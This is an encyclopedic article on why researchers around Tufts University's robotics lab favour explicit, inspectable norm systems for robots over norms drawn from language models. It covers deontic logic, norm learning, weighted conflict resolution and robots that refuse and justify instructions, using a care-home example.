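# Language models as a source of norms for robots: the critique from researchers who build explicit norm systems

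## What a norm is and where a robot can get one

Robots that work among people need a way to tell acceptable behaviour from unacceptable behaviour. A hospital robot that fetches supplies, for example, must be able to determine whose instructions to follow, which doors it may open and when to keep out of the way. A group of robotics researchers centred on Tufts University in Massachusetts holds that a robot should have explicit norm representations, in which each social or moral norm is a separate statement that a program can look up, reason with, cite and change. In the 2024 Tufts Now article *Building in Guardrails on Robots and AI*, Matthias Scheutz, who directs the university's Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory, says he began working on such programs in 2014.

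Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have since given developers a much quicker way to get norms. A developer can describe a situation in ordinary words, ask the model what the robot should do, and get a sensible-sounding answer without writing any norms. Several researchers who build explicit norm systems object to relying on such answers because, in their view, a model's norms are unstable, hard to inspect and poorly justified, and it is hard to hold anyone accountable for them.

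### Norms, preferences and values

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action in a given context. Enough members of a community must follow the instruction (prevalence) and demand that of one another (normative demand). The definition does not require punishment, since a community might never have needed it to keep a norm going.

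A norm differs from a preference or a shared habit because it carries a normative demand, meaning that people expect others to follow it. Malle and colleagues give the example of a hot day at the beach, when many people eat ice cream and many people stand in line for it. Standing in line is a norm because people expect it of each other, while nobody insists that others eat ice cream. A robot that only counted behaviours would have no reason to treat the two differently.

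Values such as fairness or dignity cover a far wider range of actions and situations than norms do. In the Tufts Now article, Scheutz gives the example of opening an umbrella over his head during a meeting, which would offend nobody's values but would plainly break a norm. He also says that machines have no values to align. He would therefore rename the "value alignment problem", the usual term for making machines behave consistently with human values, as "norm alignment".

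Norms also differ in deontic type (whether they prescribe, prohibit or permit an action) and in how strongly a community insists on them, from "frowned upon" to "forbidden". They are also very local. When Malle and colleagues asked people what one should do in various everyday scenes, such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms they collected applied to only one scene. The researchers describe this work as initial, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But if most norms belong to one kind of place, a short list of general principles will give a robot low coverage, which is the share of situations for which it has an applicable norm.

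Researchers who favour explicit norms do not all share this definition. Olson, in *A Formal Theory of Norms* (2025), defines a norm as an evaluative judgment of a behaviour, possibly in some context, and sets no condition on how many people hold it. The community conditions in the earlier definition are useful for a robot in a shared building because they rule out treating one person's wishes as everybody's rule.

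### One request, two kinds of machine

Suppose a visitor to a care home stops a robot in the corridor and asks it to bring a resident's pill bottle. The home has a norm of helping visitors and a much stronger norm that only nursing staff hand out medicines. The visitor might be a daughter who collects the bottle every week, or a stranger. The resident might be asleep, or might have sent the visitor to fetch it. For Malle and colleagues, a context includes the place, the time, the kind of event and the roles of those present, and nearly all of these bear on the request.

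Suppose first that the robot's developer uses a language model to answer the question. A program assembles a prompt from a description of the scene, the visitor's words and perhaps a list of the actions the robot can carry out. The model computes how probable each possible next word, or piece of a word, is after that text. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Many current models first generate a long stretch of intermediate reasoning in the same way. The probabilities come from training on very large amounts of text and, usually, from further training on people's judgments of earlier answers. The answer may well be "politely decline and call a nurse", with a reason, and other software can then turn it into movements. But no step in the procedure has to look up a stored norm about medicines. Scheutz told Tufts Now that ChatGPT had once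 given a good summary of his career that included a book he never wrote. He argued that when a system builds its output from likely patterns, there is no assurance that the output is true.

DIARC (Distributed Integrated Affect Reflection Cognition), the architecture that Scheutz's laboratory develops, instead divides the job among components for perception, language, belief, planning, action and other functions, which pass symbolic statements to one another. *Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture* (2016) follows one kitchen request through the system. A person says, "Can you bring me something to cut a tomato?" The language components turn the sentence into a goal, written possess(human, cutwith(tomato)), and the goal manager breaks that goal into three steps: find, pick up and bring. For the first step, another component consults stored rules about what objects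 are good for. These rules can be physical, functional or social, and each links a use to a context and to features the robot can perceive. One sample rule has an interval from 0.8 to 1 to express its uncertainty.

In this arrangement, moral reasoning takes place in the goal manager, according to *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020). It comes after grounding, the step in which the robot links each phrase in the request to a particular object or person. In the care home, the robot would first have to establish which bottle and which resident the visitor meant. The request would then become a goal in the same notation as the kitchen goal, and a program could compare it with a norm about medicines written in that notation.

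In *Scarecrows in Oz*, Williams, Matuszek and colleagues (2023) note that anyone new to DIARC must first configure it to turn text into logical statements and back, which depends heavily on hand-written rules. They add that students who want to study emotion or moral reasoning are reluctant to learn a complicated grammar formalism first.

### Supplying norms and enforcing them

For a robot to decline to hand over the pills, somebody or something has to supply the norm that medicines go through the nursing staff. A program then has to enforce the norm by checking the planned hand-over against it and blocking or changing the plan. A language model can do either job without the other, though arguments about language models often treat the two as one. A model could draft the home's norms once, for a nurse to correct and a conventional program to enforce. Or the manager could write the norms and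 paste them into a prompt, leaving the model to apply them to each request. Erratic answers could reach the resident directly in the second arrangement, but they would do limited harm in the first, because the nurse sees the draft before it takes effect.

Malle and colleagues sort the evidence from which people learn norms into four kinds, all of which have gaps. Explicit instruction is the most direct, but signs are rare and spoken instructions may be rarer still. Observed behaviour shows what people do but reveals almost nothing about prohibitions, because a person who obeys one usually does nothing noticeable. A robot could watch the care home's nurses for months without noticing that they never give a visitor someone else's pills. The consequences of behaviour help somewhat. Standing in line puts a person at a disadvantage, which suggests that they are following a norm and not a desire,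 but to use that evidence a robot has to infer people's goals and imagine what they gave up. Disapproval is very informative, but it comes after somebody has broken the norm.

The authors concluded that a robot should start with a set of legal, moral and social norms suited to its role, then learn more from the people around it. They called this mix of built-in and learned norms a "hybrid" approach. In more recent work on robots, "hybrid" often refers to a system that uses a language model for some tasks and explicit representations for others. In 2024 Scheutz similarly advised starting with the law and a few large principles, then adapting to the local culture. He also accepted that there are too many variables for anyone to represent every norm. A language model is most tempting as a source of norms here, since its training text touches on visitors, medicines, locked cupboards and many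 other matters that no designer would think to list.

Malle and colleagues sketch a scheme for enforcing norms in which prescriptions create goals for the robot, permissions leave its existing goals in place and prohibitions stop it from pursuing a goal. Comparing every possible course of action with every norm would soon overload the computer, so they suggest limiting the robot to a small range of contexts, or having it plan mainly from the prescriptions that apply where it is. If a requested goal matched none of those prescriptions, the robot could say that the task was not among its duties and ask for clarification. Scheutz has also patented a more drastic safeguard, which copies the robot's operating system and tries out the behaviour in simulation. It overrides the robot or shuts it down if the behaviour fails the test, though someone still has to decide what counts as failing.

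### What the critics ask of a norm source

Four terms recur in the dispute. A norm source is stable if it gives the same verdict on the same case when someone repeats the question, rewords it or installs a new version. It is inspectable, in a sense close to Olson's, if a person can examine the system's internal state and find the path that actually led from the request to the action. A decision is justifiable if the robot can cite the norm that the action served or would have broken, rather than the cause of the action. A robot is accountable if identifiable people must answer for its actions, submit them to judgment and correct what went wrong.

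The last of these concerns people more than machines. In *Accountability in Computer Systems*, Kroll places the duty to answer for a system on those who create, operate and control it. A robot can recite the medicines norm perfectly without anyone being responsible for the pills. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, nevertheless tied accountability to the robot's design. They argued that basic social coordination and moral reasoning between people and AI systems require an architecture that can represent norms explicitly. They were criticizing inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people value from how they behave, so the core of the position predates the dispute over language models.

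### The researchers

Most of the critics have worked with Scheutz or with one of his former students. Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, wrote *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (2014) with Scheutz, five years before their joint definition of a norm. Thomas Arnold, whose background is in the study of religion, is a research associate at the Tufts laboratory, according to AI and Faith. Kasenberg was a graduate research assistant there from 2015 to 2018 and worked on applying moral and social norms where the outcomes of actions are uncertain. Vasanth Sarathy practised intellectual-property law before earning a doctorate in 2020 under Scheutz and the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Tufts now lists him as a research assistant professor.

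Gordon Briggs and Tom Williams both earned doctorates at Tufts and co-wrote *Novel Mechanisms for Natural Human-Robot Interactions in the DIARC Architecture* (2013) with Scheutz. Briggs later joined the US Naval Research Laboratory. Williams finished his doctorate in 2017 and now runs a robotics laboratory at the Colorado School of Mines, according to the school's *Faculty Directory*. Briggs, Williams and Scheutz later wrote *Why and How Robots Should Say No* with Ryan Blake Jackson, also at Mines. Ruchen Wen is connected to the Tufts group through Williams, who supervised her doctorate at Mines from 2018 to 2023, according to the dates in her *Curriculum Vitae*. She then joined Cynthia Matuszek, a co-author of *Scarecrows in Oz*, at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. Because these researchers are so closely connected, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected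 researchers would be.

These researchers disagree on some points, but few of them want to keep language models out of robots. Williams and colleagues accept a model as a "Scarecrow", a brainless stand-in for a component that nobody has yet built properly, and show how one could take over DIARC's translation between text and logic. They also accept permanent use of a model if it is the best parser available and meets the researcher's needs. In their reporting guidelines, Matuszek, Williams and colleagues (2025), including Wen, write that such uses had spread to vision, manipulation, planning and reasoning. The *Our Team* page of the Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory at Tufts lists one doctoral student who is adding generative AI to robots' symbolic architectures and another who combines symbolic reasoning with language models.

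Sarathy and Scheutz have also measured what a model adds. *On Evaluating LLM Integration into Robotic Architectures* (Sarathy, Fawn and colleagues, 2025) describes four depths at which a model can enter a robot. It can reword instructions for the existing parser, replace single components, replace the whole language system, or replace everything between the sensors and the motors. At the shallowest depth the model need not influence the robot's norms, while at the deepest it would both supply and enforce them.

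The team compared the rewording arrangement with one in which the model replaces the parser. They expected rewording, which is easier to explain, to do at least as well and to be preferable for trustworthy robots, but it did worse. With the larger of two Llama 2 models and a list of the robot's actions and properties in the prompt, the replacement parser named the right action or property in 98% of test utterances, against 73% for rewording. When the utterances involved actions and properties absent from the training data, the replacement parser's score fell to 23% and rewording's to zero. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and newer models are far stronger, so these figures are a poor guide to current performance. The test also covered only understanding instructions, not judging them. To deal with a model's unpredictability, the team suggests checking its output against logical or symbolic constraints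 before the robot moves.

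## 2014–2019: Writing norms down so that a robot can reason with them

The case for explicit norms began with an example close to the pill-bottle request. *Think and Do the Right Thing* (Scheutz and Malle, 2014) describes a robot that looks after a largely immobile person at home. It must keep the person's pain as low as possible and get a remote supervisor's permission before giving any medication. One morning the person is in severe pain and asks for a painkiller that would do no harm. The wireless connection is down, so the robot cannot reach the supervisor and will fail one of its obligations whatever it does.

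Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, writes OA for "A is obligatory". In a dilemma, OA and OB both hold, but nobody can do both A and B. A program that stores the two rules above can still derive an obligation to give the drug and an obligation not to give it. Scheutz and Malle suggest one possible solution, the principle that "ought implies can". The robot cannot get permission, so it has no obligation to get it, and it may then drop the ban on unauthorised medication too. It would keep a record of this reasoning for the supervisor. This would be an alarming general policy, since any network failure would free the robot from having to ask. But a supervisor who reads the record can at least find the faulty step and forbid it.

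Scheutz and Malle argue that changing whom the available actions would harm is enough to turn almost any decision into a dilemma of this kind. That supports giving robots some means of weighing obligations, though not necessarily an explicit one. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, conclude that norms must be explicit and open to the robot's own inspection, for two reasons. People respond to blame by referring to norms, so a robot must be able to communicate its own. It must also be able to learn new ones, if possible from a single spoken instruction, because nobody can install them all beforehand.

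### The components of moral competence

Scheutz and Malle's list of what such a robot needs starts with a "moral core". The core contains the concepts of permissible, obligatory and forbidden, the words for them, the norms themselves and an understanding of what it means to break one. The robot also needs processes that detect violations and work out who is to blame. It needs some representation of moral emotions to help it predict people's reactions. Its planner must treat norms as constraints, and it must be able to discuss all this in ordinary language, including its reasons for breaking a norm.

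In *Moral Competence in Social Robots*, Malle and Scheutz grouped these abilities into four components: norms and the language for them, moral cognition and emotion, decision and action, and communication. *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, published a year later, lists five because it separates vocabulary from norms. In every version, the other abilities depend on the norm system. A robot can also be partly competent. For instance, people might trust a robot that recognises violations to work as a security monitor, but not to make its own decisions.

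The Tufts laboratory began with a small addition to DIARC's Action Manager, the component that carries out scripted sequences of actions. Each script now came with a list of impermissible actions. If the next action was on the list, the manager looked for a permissible substitute or a whole new plan. If it found neither, it checked whether the robot's moral reasoner, if it had one, would override the ban. Without an override, the script failed. A second list held impermissible states, since it is easier to forbid letting a patient become dehydrated than to list every action that could lead to it. Somebody had to write both lists, and checking states is much harder than checking actions, because the program has to work out whether a goal implies a forbidden state, and that reasoning may never finish.

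### Six properties of human norms

The researchers looked at how people represent norms to decide what such lists should contain. *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* (Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil, 2015) named four properties of the human norm system. By 2019, Malle and colleagues had listed six, each with a consequence for robot design.

| Property of human norms | What a robot needs |
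|---|---|
| They prescribe, prohibit or permit | A label for the type of each norm, and a planner that treats the types differently |
| They depend on context | A way to recognise the context and bring up the norms that belong to it |
| Most of the community follows them | An estimate of how many people comply; the designer supplies a starting value and the robot revises it by watching and asking |
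| Communities insist on some more than others | A value for normative demand, based on how many people comply, how forcefully they insist and how they react to violations |
| They conflict | A procedure that compares the demands and keeps the cost of violations low |
| They have a structure | A network with strong or widely shared norms at its core and links between norms that arise together |

The evidence for these properties varies. In four studies reported in *Graded Representations of Norm Strength*, Malle found that people consistently agree on which expressions signal a stronger or weaker prohibition or prescription. Malle and colleagues admit that little is known about the network, and they offer the core-and-periphery picture as a plausible hypothesis.

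The claim about context rests on surveys in which people looked at photographs of everyday scenes, such as a library, a cave and a restaurant, and had a minute to type what one is supposed, allowed or forbidden to do there. The figure of 95% for norms tied to a single scene covers only the seven prescribed actions that people named most often for each of eight scenes, according to *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* (Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, 2017). For permitted actions, the share was 84%. *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) uses the top ten for each scene and reports 87.5% for prescriptions but only 46% for prohibitions.

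Even these figures probably exaggerate how much norms differ between settings, because they include only what came to mind within a minute. Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017), in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, also showed people a picture with 14 actions, half from that scene's top seven and half from other scenes. People accepted 97% of the scene's own actions as permitted, but also 66% of those from other scenes. Walking was not among the library's top seven, yet 91% of people agreed that one may walk there. The researchers had also counted "listening" and "listening to music" as different actions, which makes each scene's list look more distinctive. So norms vary with the setting, but by less than the 95% figure suggests, and prohibitions vary least. A designer could therefore hope to cover many rooms with a fairly small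 set of prohibitions.

The figures for prevalence need the same caution. Malle and colleagues report 94% for the most prevalent norm in a scene and 21% for the eighth. These are the shares of people who stated a norm, not of people who obey it, and people forget some norms when they have only a minute to list them. Only 32% typed that one may use computers in a library, but 95% agreed when asked.

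### From "if C, then ought A" to D(A, C)

The obvious way to tie a norm to a context is with a conditional, C → OA, which means that if context C holds, action A is obligatory. Scheutz and Malle wrote the painkiller case this way in 2014. This causes a problem because in classical logic a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. For a robot in the kitchen, "if I am in the library, I ought to shout" is true simply because the robot is not in the library.

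Rules about what to do after breaking another rule cause worse difficulties. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm described the problem in 1963, and a care-home version runs as follows:

1. The robot ought to bring a resident her tea.
2. It ought to be the case that, if the robot brings the tea, it tells her it is coming.
3. If the robot does not bring the tea, it ought not to tell her it is coming.
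4. The robot does not bring the tea.

All four sentences can be true together, but in standard deontic logic sentences 1 and 2 yield an obligation to tell her, and sentences 3 and 4 yield an obligation not to. The system does not allow both. Moving the "ought" in sentence 2 or 3 removes the contradiction, but the altered sentence then follows from one of the others, even though each adds something in ordinary speech. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* describes both the contradiction and the redundancy in many systems of this kind. Conditional obligation is an old problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* mentions failed attempts to combine "ought" with this kind of conditional in Georg Henrik von Wright's 1951 work.

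Malle and colleagues propose writing D(A, C) instead, which relates an action A directly to a context C. D is the deontic type, such as "prohibited". "Prohibited (hand over medicine, care-home corridor)" concerns only that action in that context. When the robot is somewhere else, the norm doesn't apply, and nothing follows from C being false. The proposal is a notation, not a complete logic, so it leaves open how a robot should reason once it has broken a norm.

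They then turn D into a number: 0 for prohibited, 0.5 for permitted and 1 for prescribed, with weaker and stronger norms in between. An interval around the number expresses uncertainty, which they use to represent prevalence. To use invented values, handing over medicine in the corridor might have a value of 0.02 and an interval from 0 to 0.05, meaning a near-absolute ban with little uncertainty. Stopping to greet a visitor might have a value of 0.7 and an interval from 0.5 to 0.9, meaning a mild expectation that some staff ignore. In their 2020 chapter, Malle and colleagues instead use a scale from −1 to +1, with permission at 0.

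### Learning norms from other people

The intervals in Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle's learning method instead express how far the evidence supports the claim that a norm applies, not how strongly people insist on it. A trivial norm that certainly applies would therefore score as high as a serious one. In the library example, "forbidden to yell" has the interval [0.9, 1], which is strong evidence for the ban. "Obligatory to talk" has [0, 0.3], which is fairly strong evidence that no such obligation exists.

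These intervals come from Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical treatment of evidence that distinguishes a lack of evidence from evenly divided evidence. The lower end, called belief, is the support for a claim. The upper end, called plausibility, is 1 minus the support for its opposite. A robot with no evidence starts at [0, 1].

Evidence can come from a reader, a librarian or a sign on the wall. Each source endorses a norm, rejects it or gives no information about it, and the designer can count some sources as more reliable than others. After each source, the program updates both ends of the interval by the same rule:

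new value = p₁ × old value + p₂ × value given the new evidence, where p₁ + p₂ = 1

Suppose p₁ is 0.9 and the question is whether talking is allowed in the library. One person's "yes" changes [0, 1] to [0.1, 1], and a second "yes" changes it to [0.19, 1]. A "no" then gives [0.17, 0.9]. Each clear answer, yes or no, narrows the interval by a tenth of its current width. The width therefore shows how much evidence the robot has taken in, and the position shows which answer the evidence favors.

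Sarathy and colleagues tested the method with two simulated agents that moved from a library into a boardroom. The first always had correct information about which room it was in, while the second had ambiguous information near the door, so its observations there counted towards both rooms. Of the people surveyed, 42% thought that one may talk in the library, and 100% thought that one may talk in the boardroom. The first agent ended with an interval of 0.27 to 0.64 for talking in the library, which contains the survey figure. Ambiguity about the room left the second with a narrower interval of 0.57 to 0.78, which indicates more confidence but excludes the survey figure.

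The test was also easier than real observation, because the "observations" were survey answers in which each person gave a yes or no for each action on a list. In a real library, a person does one or two things, and the robot has to guess about the rest. The researchers tested only permissions, and the program could judge only candidate norms that somebody had already listed. It also keeps a separate hypothesis for every combination of true and false norms on that list, so six norms require 64 hypotheses and fourteen require more than 16,000.

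### Choosing between norms that conflict

In standard deontic logic, one can derive from two conflicting obligations that everything is obligatory, an absurd result known as normative explosion. Kasenberg and Scheutz avoid this by treating a conflict as a planning problem. Their program looks for the course of action that breaks the least important norms for the shortest time.

They describe the robot's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, a starting state and, for every state and action, the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Most such models also have rewards, but this method leaves them out and instead labels each state with the statements that are true in it, such as "the room is clean". The planner produces a policy, which tells the robot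 what to do in each situation.

Each norm is a formula in linear temporal logic with a positive weight. The symbol G means "at all future times", so "do not be damaged" becomes G ¬robotDamaged. Other symbols stand for "at some future time", "at the next step" and "until". The program converts each formula into an automaton, a simple device that reads the history of events one step at a time and tracks whether the history satisfies the norm.

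At every step the planner chooses an action and also decides, for each norm, whether to keep or suspend it. While a norm is suspended its automaton ignores what happens, and the plan incurs a cost equal to the norm's weight. The total is:

violation cost = Σₜ γᵗ × (sum of the weights of the norms suspended at step t)

Kasenberg and Scheutz set the discount factor γ at 0.99, so later violations count slightly less. The program repeatedly improves its estimates of the expected cost from each state until they settle, then picks the actions with the lowest expected cost.

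They tried the method on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot. Keeping the rooms clean had a weight of 1, not talking to people who are speaking had 5, avoiding damage to the robot had 200, and protecting people from injury had 40,000. When a puddle threatened to damage the robot, the robot waited three steps for the water to evaporate, which incurred a penalty of 2.97 instead of 200. When it found broken glass, it vacuumed it up and took the damage, because leaving the glass for even one step would have incurred a penalty of at least 5,001. In another run, where the robot could warn the person about the glass, it interrupted their phone call to do so and then left the glass on the floor forever, for a penalty of 103.96.

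That last choice depends on the discount factor. At 0.99, neglecting a duty of weight 1 forever carries a penalty of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100, half the penalty for damaging the robot. At 0.995 it would be 200, and with the phone call added, vacuuming would become the plan with the lower penalty. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting future wrongs is debatable. They call the simulation a proof of concept. It shows that the method can produce sensible choices in a very small world with hand-picked weights.

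### The care-home request in numbers

The same method can handle the visitor who asks for a resident's pill bottle. Suppose the robot has three norms, with invented weights:

- Do not leave a visitor's request unmet: 2 for each minute.
- Leave it to the nursing staff to hand out medicines: 100 for each violation.
- Do not interrupt a nurse who is with a resident: 10 for each violation.

The robot can hand over the bottle, which takes a minute. It can ask the visitor to wait 20 minutes until the nurses finish their round. Or it can fetch a nurse, which takes three minutes, with an even chance that she is with a resident when the robot arrives. Without the discount, the expected costs are:

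| Plan | Unmet request | Medicines | Interruption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over the bottle | 1 × 2 = 2 | 100 | 0 | 102 |
| Ask the visitor to wait | 20 × 2 = 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Fetch a nurse | 3 × 2 = 6 | 0 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 11 |

Fetching a nurse easily has the lowest total penalty. If the home's manager raises the weight on interruptions from 10 to 80, that plan's penalty becomes 6 + 40 = 46, and the robot asks the visitor to wait instead. If somebody sets the medicines norm at 8 instead of 100, handing over the bottle has a penalty of 10, so the robot chooses it over fetching a nurse at 11. The wording of the norms is the same in all three cases. Anybody who dislikes the outcome can find the number responsible and change it, but one carelessly chosen number can also make the robot give pills to a stranger.

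Adding up penalties also means that a long enough wait can outweigh the medicines norm, which the manager might not expect. If no nurse is available and the visitor would have to wait an hour, the penalty for waiting rises to 120. The penalty for handing over the pills is only 102, so the robot hands them over. Kasenberg and Scheutz mention lexicographic ordering as an alternative for future work. Under such an ordering, no amount of inconvenience could outweigh the medicines norm. Malle and colleagues suggest in the 2020 chapter that a robot might have to consult a supervisor before making certain trade-offs.

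In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, Kasenberg and Scheutz present an algorithm that infers the weights from observed behaviour, but it needs the norms themselves as input.

### Contexts, computation and the supply of norms

The calculation assumes that the robot knows it is facing a visitor, a request for medicine and a busy nurse. In 2015 Malle and Scheutz called recognising the context the biggest challenge in detecting violations, though not an insurmountable one. Four years later Malle and colleagues wrote that machines had become much better at classifying objects but still could not recognise the relations that define a context. A robot might recognise a person, a bottle and a corridor but be unable to tell that the person's role means they should not have the bottle.

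They suggested that a robot that works in only a few contexts could carry a list of reliable clues to each one. Norms and contexts could also help to identify each other. A few objects might activate some norms, which would point to a likely context, and the robot could then look for further signs of that context. Alternatively, the robot could skip identifying the overall context and let each object or event activate its own norms.

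The time and memory that Kasenberg and Scheutz's method needs grow exponentially with the number of norms. The robot can keep or suspend each norm, so four norms give 16 combinations for every physical action and twenty give more than a million. The researchers said the method would quickly become unworkable even for moderately sized sets of norms. Considering only the relevant norms would reduce the computation, and the 2020 chapter proposes a separate decision process for each context, but a robot that misjudged the context would plan with the wrong norms. The method also assumes that the robot knows the probability of every outcome, which the researchers admit is rarely true.

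The coverage problem is the hardest to solve through engineering, and the researchers acknowledged it themselves. Kasenberg (2018) wrote in *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains* that people may have too many norms to program in advance, and that norms vary between cultures and over time. Sarathy (2019) argued in *Learning Context-Sensitive Norms under Uncertainty* that a fixed set is not enough, because norms change as members join and leave a society. Yet Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner requires somebody to specify both the norms and their weights.

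Malle, Rosen and colleagues ask directly where the norms should come from. For a nursing assistant robot, they would survey the community, read training materials and hospital manuals, and interview the people affected. From this they would build a "starting norm base". The robot would then refine it in a game where it proposes actions and people correct its norms, its reading of the context or the strength it gives to a norm. The researchers had not yet tested the full scheme, and it would need a good deal of human work for each new role and community.

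## 2015–2022: Refusal, justification and the first critique of learned values

Between 2015 and 2022, the researchers around DIARC wrote programs that let a robot refuse an instruction and explain why. A robot that refuses to hand over the pill bottle has to give its reason, because otherwise the visitor cannot tell whether it misheard, broke down or has a rule against the request. In the same years, the researchers made their first case against robots that learn values by watching people.

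### The checks before a robot obeys

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, list five conditions that should hold before a robot accepts an instruction:

1. Knowledge: the robot knows how to do the task.
2. Capacity: it is physically able to do it.
3. Priority and timing: it can do it now.
4. Social role: its role gives it an obligation to do this for this person.
5. Permissibility: the task breaks no norm.

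Most earlier robots that could refuse an instruction did so only because they lacked the knowledge or ability to carry it out. Briggs and colleagues imagine two robots without the social checks. One follows a stranger down the street because the stranger asked it to. The other is asked by a contractor for one more floor plank and rips a board off the neighbour's fence.

The program works in four steps. First, it determines whether the words are an instruction. Second, it checks whether the robot has a script or plan for the task, and if there is none, the robot says that it does not know how. Third, it applies inference rules under which the robot should adopt the goal if it has an obligation to the speaker and no norm permits it to leave the task undone. In the 2015 version, a supervisor's wishes create obligations, except for some goals reserved for an administrator, and the only norm lets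 the robot decline anything that might harm someone, including itself. Fourth, the robot attempts the task and reports the cause if it fails.

In the demonstration, a small humanoid robot stands on a desk. A person tells it to sit down and stand up, and it does both. When the person tells it to walk forward, its sonar detects no surface ahead, and it replies that it cannot because there is no support. The person repeats the order. The robot has now stored the belief that there is no support ahead, so it rejects the order one step earlier, at the safety rule, and objects that walking is unsafe. The person promises to catch it. The robot accepts this and walks forward at the next order.

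The robot therefore gives two different reasons for refusing the same order, each based on the check that failed. The person's promise to catch the robot works because the safety rule allows exceptions. But the published rules don't test whether the person can catch the robot or intends to, and a visitor's claim that "the nurse said it was fine" could work in the same way.

### How the failed rule becomes the reason

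In *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications*, Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams (2022) have the robot check the speaker's authority first, then its own capability, obligations and norms. The order matters because the robot reports only the first check that fails. If a request is both forbidden and unfamiliar, answering "I do not know how" suggests that the robot would otherwise comply. Briggs and colleagues cite evidence that even asking a clarifying question when the robot should refuse can have a bad influence on the speaker and bystanders. Checking authority first avoids this problem with strangers, but a person with authority would still hear about the robot's abilities before its norms.

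One of the 2022 demonstrations closely resembles the pill-bottle case. A person asks a robot for a mug. The robot's database records that the mug belongs to Ravenna and includes a rule that using someone's property without their permission is improper. Giving the mug away would count as using it, so the robot derives that it should not do so. The program then turns the conditions of the rule that blocked the action into a "because" clause: the mug belongs to Ravenna, and the robot needs her permission. With a suitable rule about medicines, the care-home robot could produce its refusal in the same way.

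The mechanism also handles actions the robot cannot perform. A person teaches a robot without legs a four-step squat and then asks it to squat. The program searches the new script for a step the robot cannot perform, and the robot answers that it does not know how to crouch down. In another demonstration, a robot refuses to walk backward because it has no rear sensors. The person says the area is safe, and the robot replies that it cannot know this because it does not trust the speaker. Checking trust closes the gap in the 2015 demonstration, but the reply is impolite. Scheutz and colleagues add that a robot could help an impostor by revealing whom it trusts.

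These are prepared demonstrations, and the researchers describe their methods as very limited, because a robot would have to foresee an action's remote effects to judge instructions in general. The videos show that a robot with the right rule can give the right reason, but not how often a robot in a real building would have that rule.

People respond to robots that refuse. Briggs and colleagues describe experiments in which participants told a robot to knock over towers of soda cans, including a red one that the robot had just built. When the robot protested against knocking over the red tower, nearly all participants who still had other towers to choose from switched to one of those. Between a third and a half of participants ended the task before the robot had made all its protests. A hidden operator controlled the robot, so the experiments tested people's reactions, not the program's judgment.

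The wording of a refusal also matters. In another experiment, 58 people watched videos in which someone asked a robot for a hint in a board game or to check another player's wallet for money. Viewers found an outright rebuke too harsh a response to the hint request. There was weaker evidence that a mild "are you sure?" was not harsh enough for the wallet request. A robot that phrases every refusal as "I should not, because" cannot adjust its harshness to the request.

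### Justifying and correcting what the robot did

People also ask about things a robot has already done, and a good answer has to compare the action with its alternatives. In *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions*, Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019) enabled a planner much like the vacuum-cleaning robot's to give such answers. Its norms had priority levels as well as weights, so the planner could order them lexicographically, which Kasenberg and Scheutz had left for future work.

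Their simulated robot goes shopping for a user who wants a pair of glasses and a watch but has given it enough money for only one. It has a rule to leave the shop with both items and a higher-priority rule against leaving with anything it has not bought. It buys the glasses. When the user asks why something happened, the program first checks that it did happen and, if not, corrects the user. It then looks for a course of action with a different outcome. If none exists, the robot replies that the alternative was impossible. Otherwise, the program compares the norms that the two courses break. The robot can therefore say that it could have left with both items, but only by breaking a more important rule, and name that rule if asked.

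The program's answer is a justification in the critics' sense because it uses the same rules and priorities that determined the plan and cites the norm that the alternative would have broken. It is not a record of what the planner considered, since the program constructs the alternative after the question is asked.

The researchers asked 89 people to rate written conversations from three versions of the system. One gave the full answers. Another gave the same content in clumsy wording close to the logical notation. A third gave vague replies, for instance that the alternative would have broken more important rules. The full answers scored best for clarity and for how well people felt they understood the robot's decision-making. They also produced more trust than the clumsy ones, but their lead in trust over the vague ones was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). Since the vague replies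 left out the content of the norms, the study is only weak evidence that naming a norm increases trust.

A user can also change a norm that the robot can state. In a companion paper, *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (2019), the user tells the shopping robot that it must not leave the store. The program adds the norm, and the robot then lists leaving the store among its violations. The user can remove the norm by saying "You may leave the store". The user can also use "suppose" to find out what the robot would have done under different norms, then adopt the change by saying "make it so".

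This is a clear example of what the critics mean by correction, since one sentence changes one norm and the user can see the effect in advance. It is also a hazard, because the program does not check who is speaking and a visitor who found the right words could delete the medicines norm. The researchers suggest letting only trusted users remove norms and making some moral norms permanent.

### The case against inferring values from behaviour

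In 2017 the rival to explicit norms was inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives rewards and penalties and looks for the behaviour that earns the highest total. The inverse method infers from observed behaviour the rewards that would explain it. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a household robot that watches its owner get out of bed, grind something brown in a noisy machine, add hot water and milk, and then seem happy. The robot should learn that the owner values coffee in the morning, without anyone having to write that value down.

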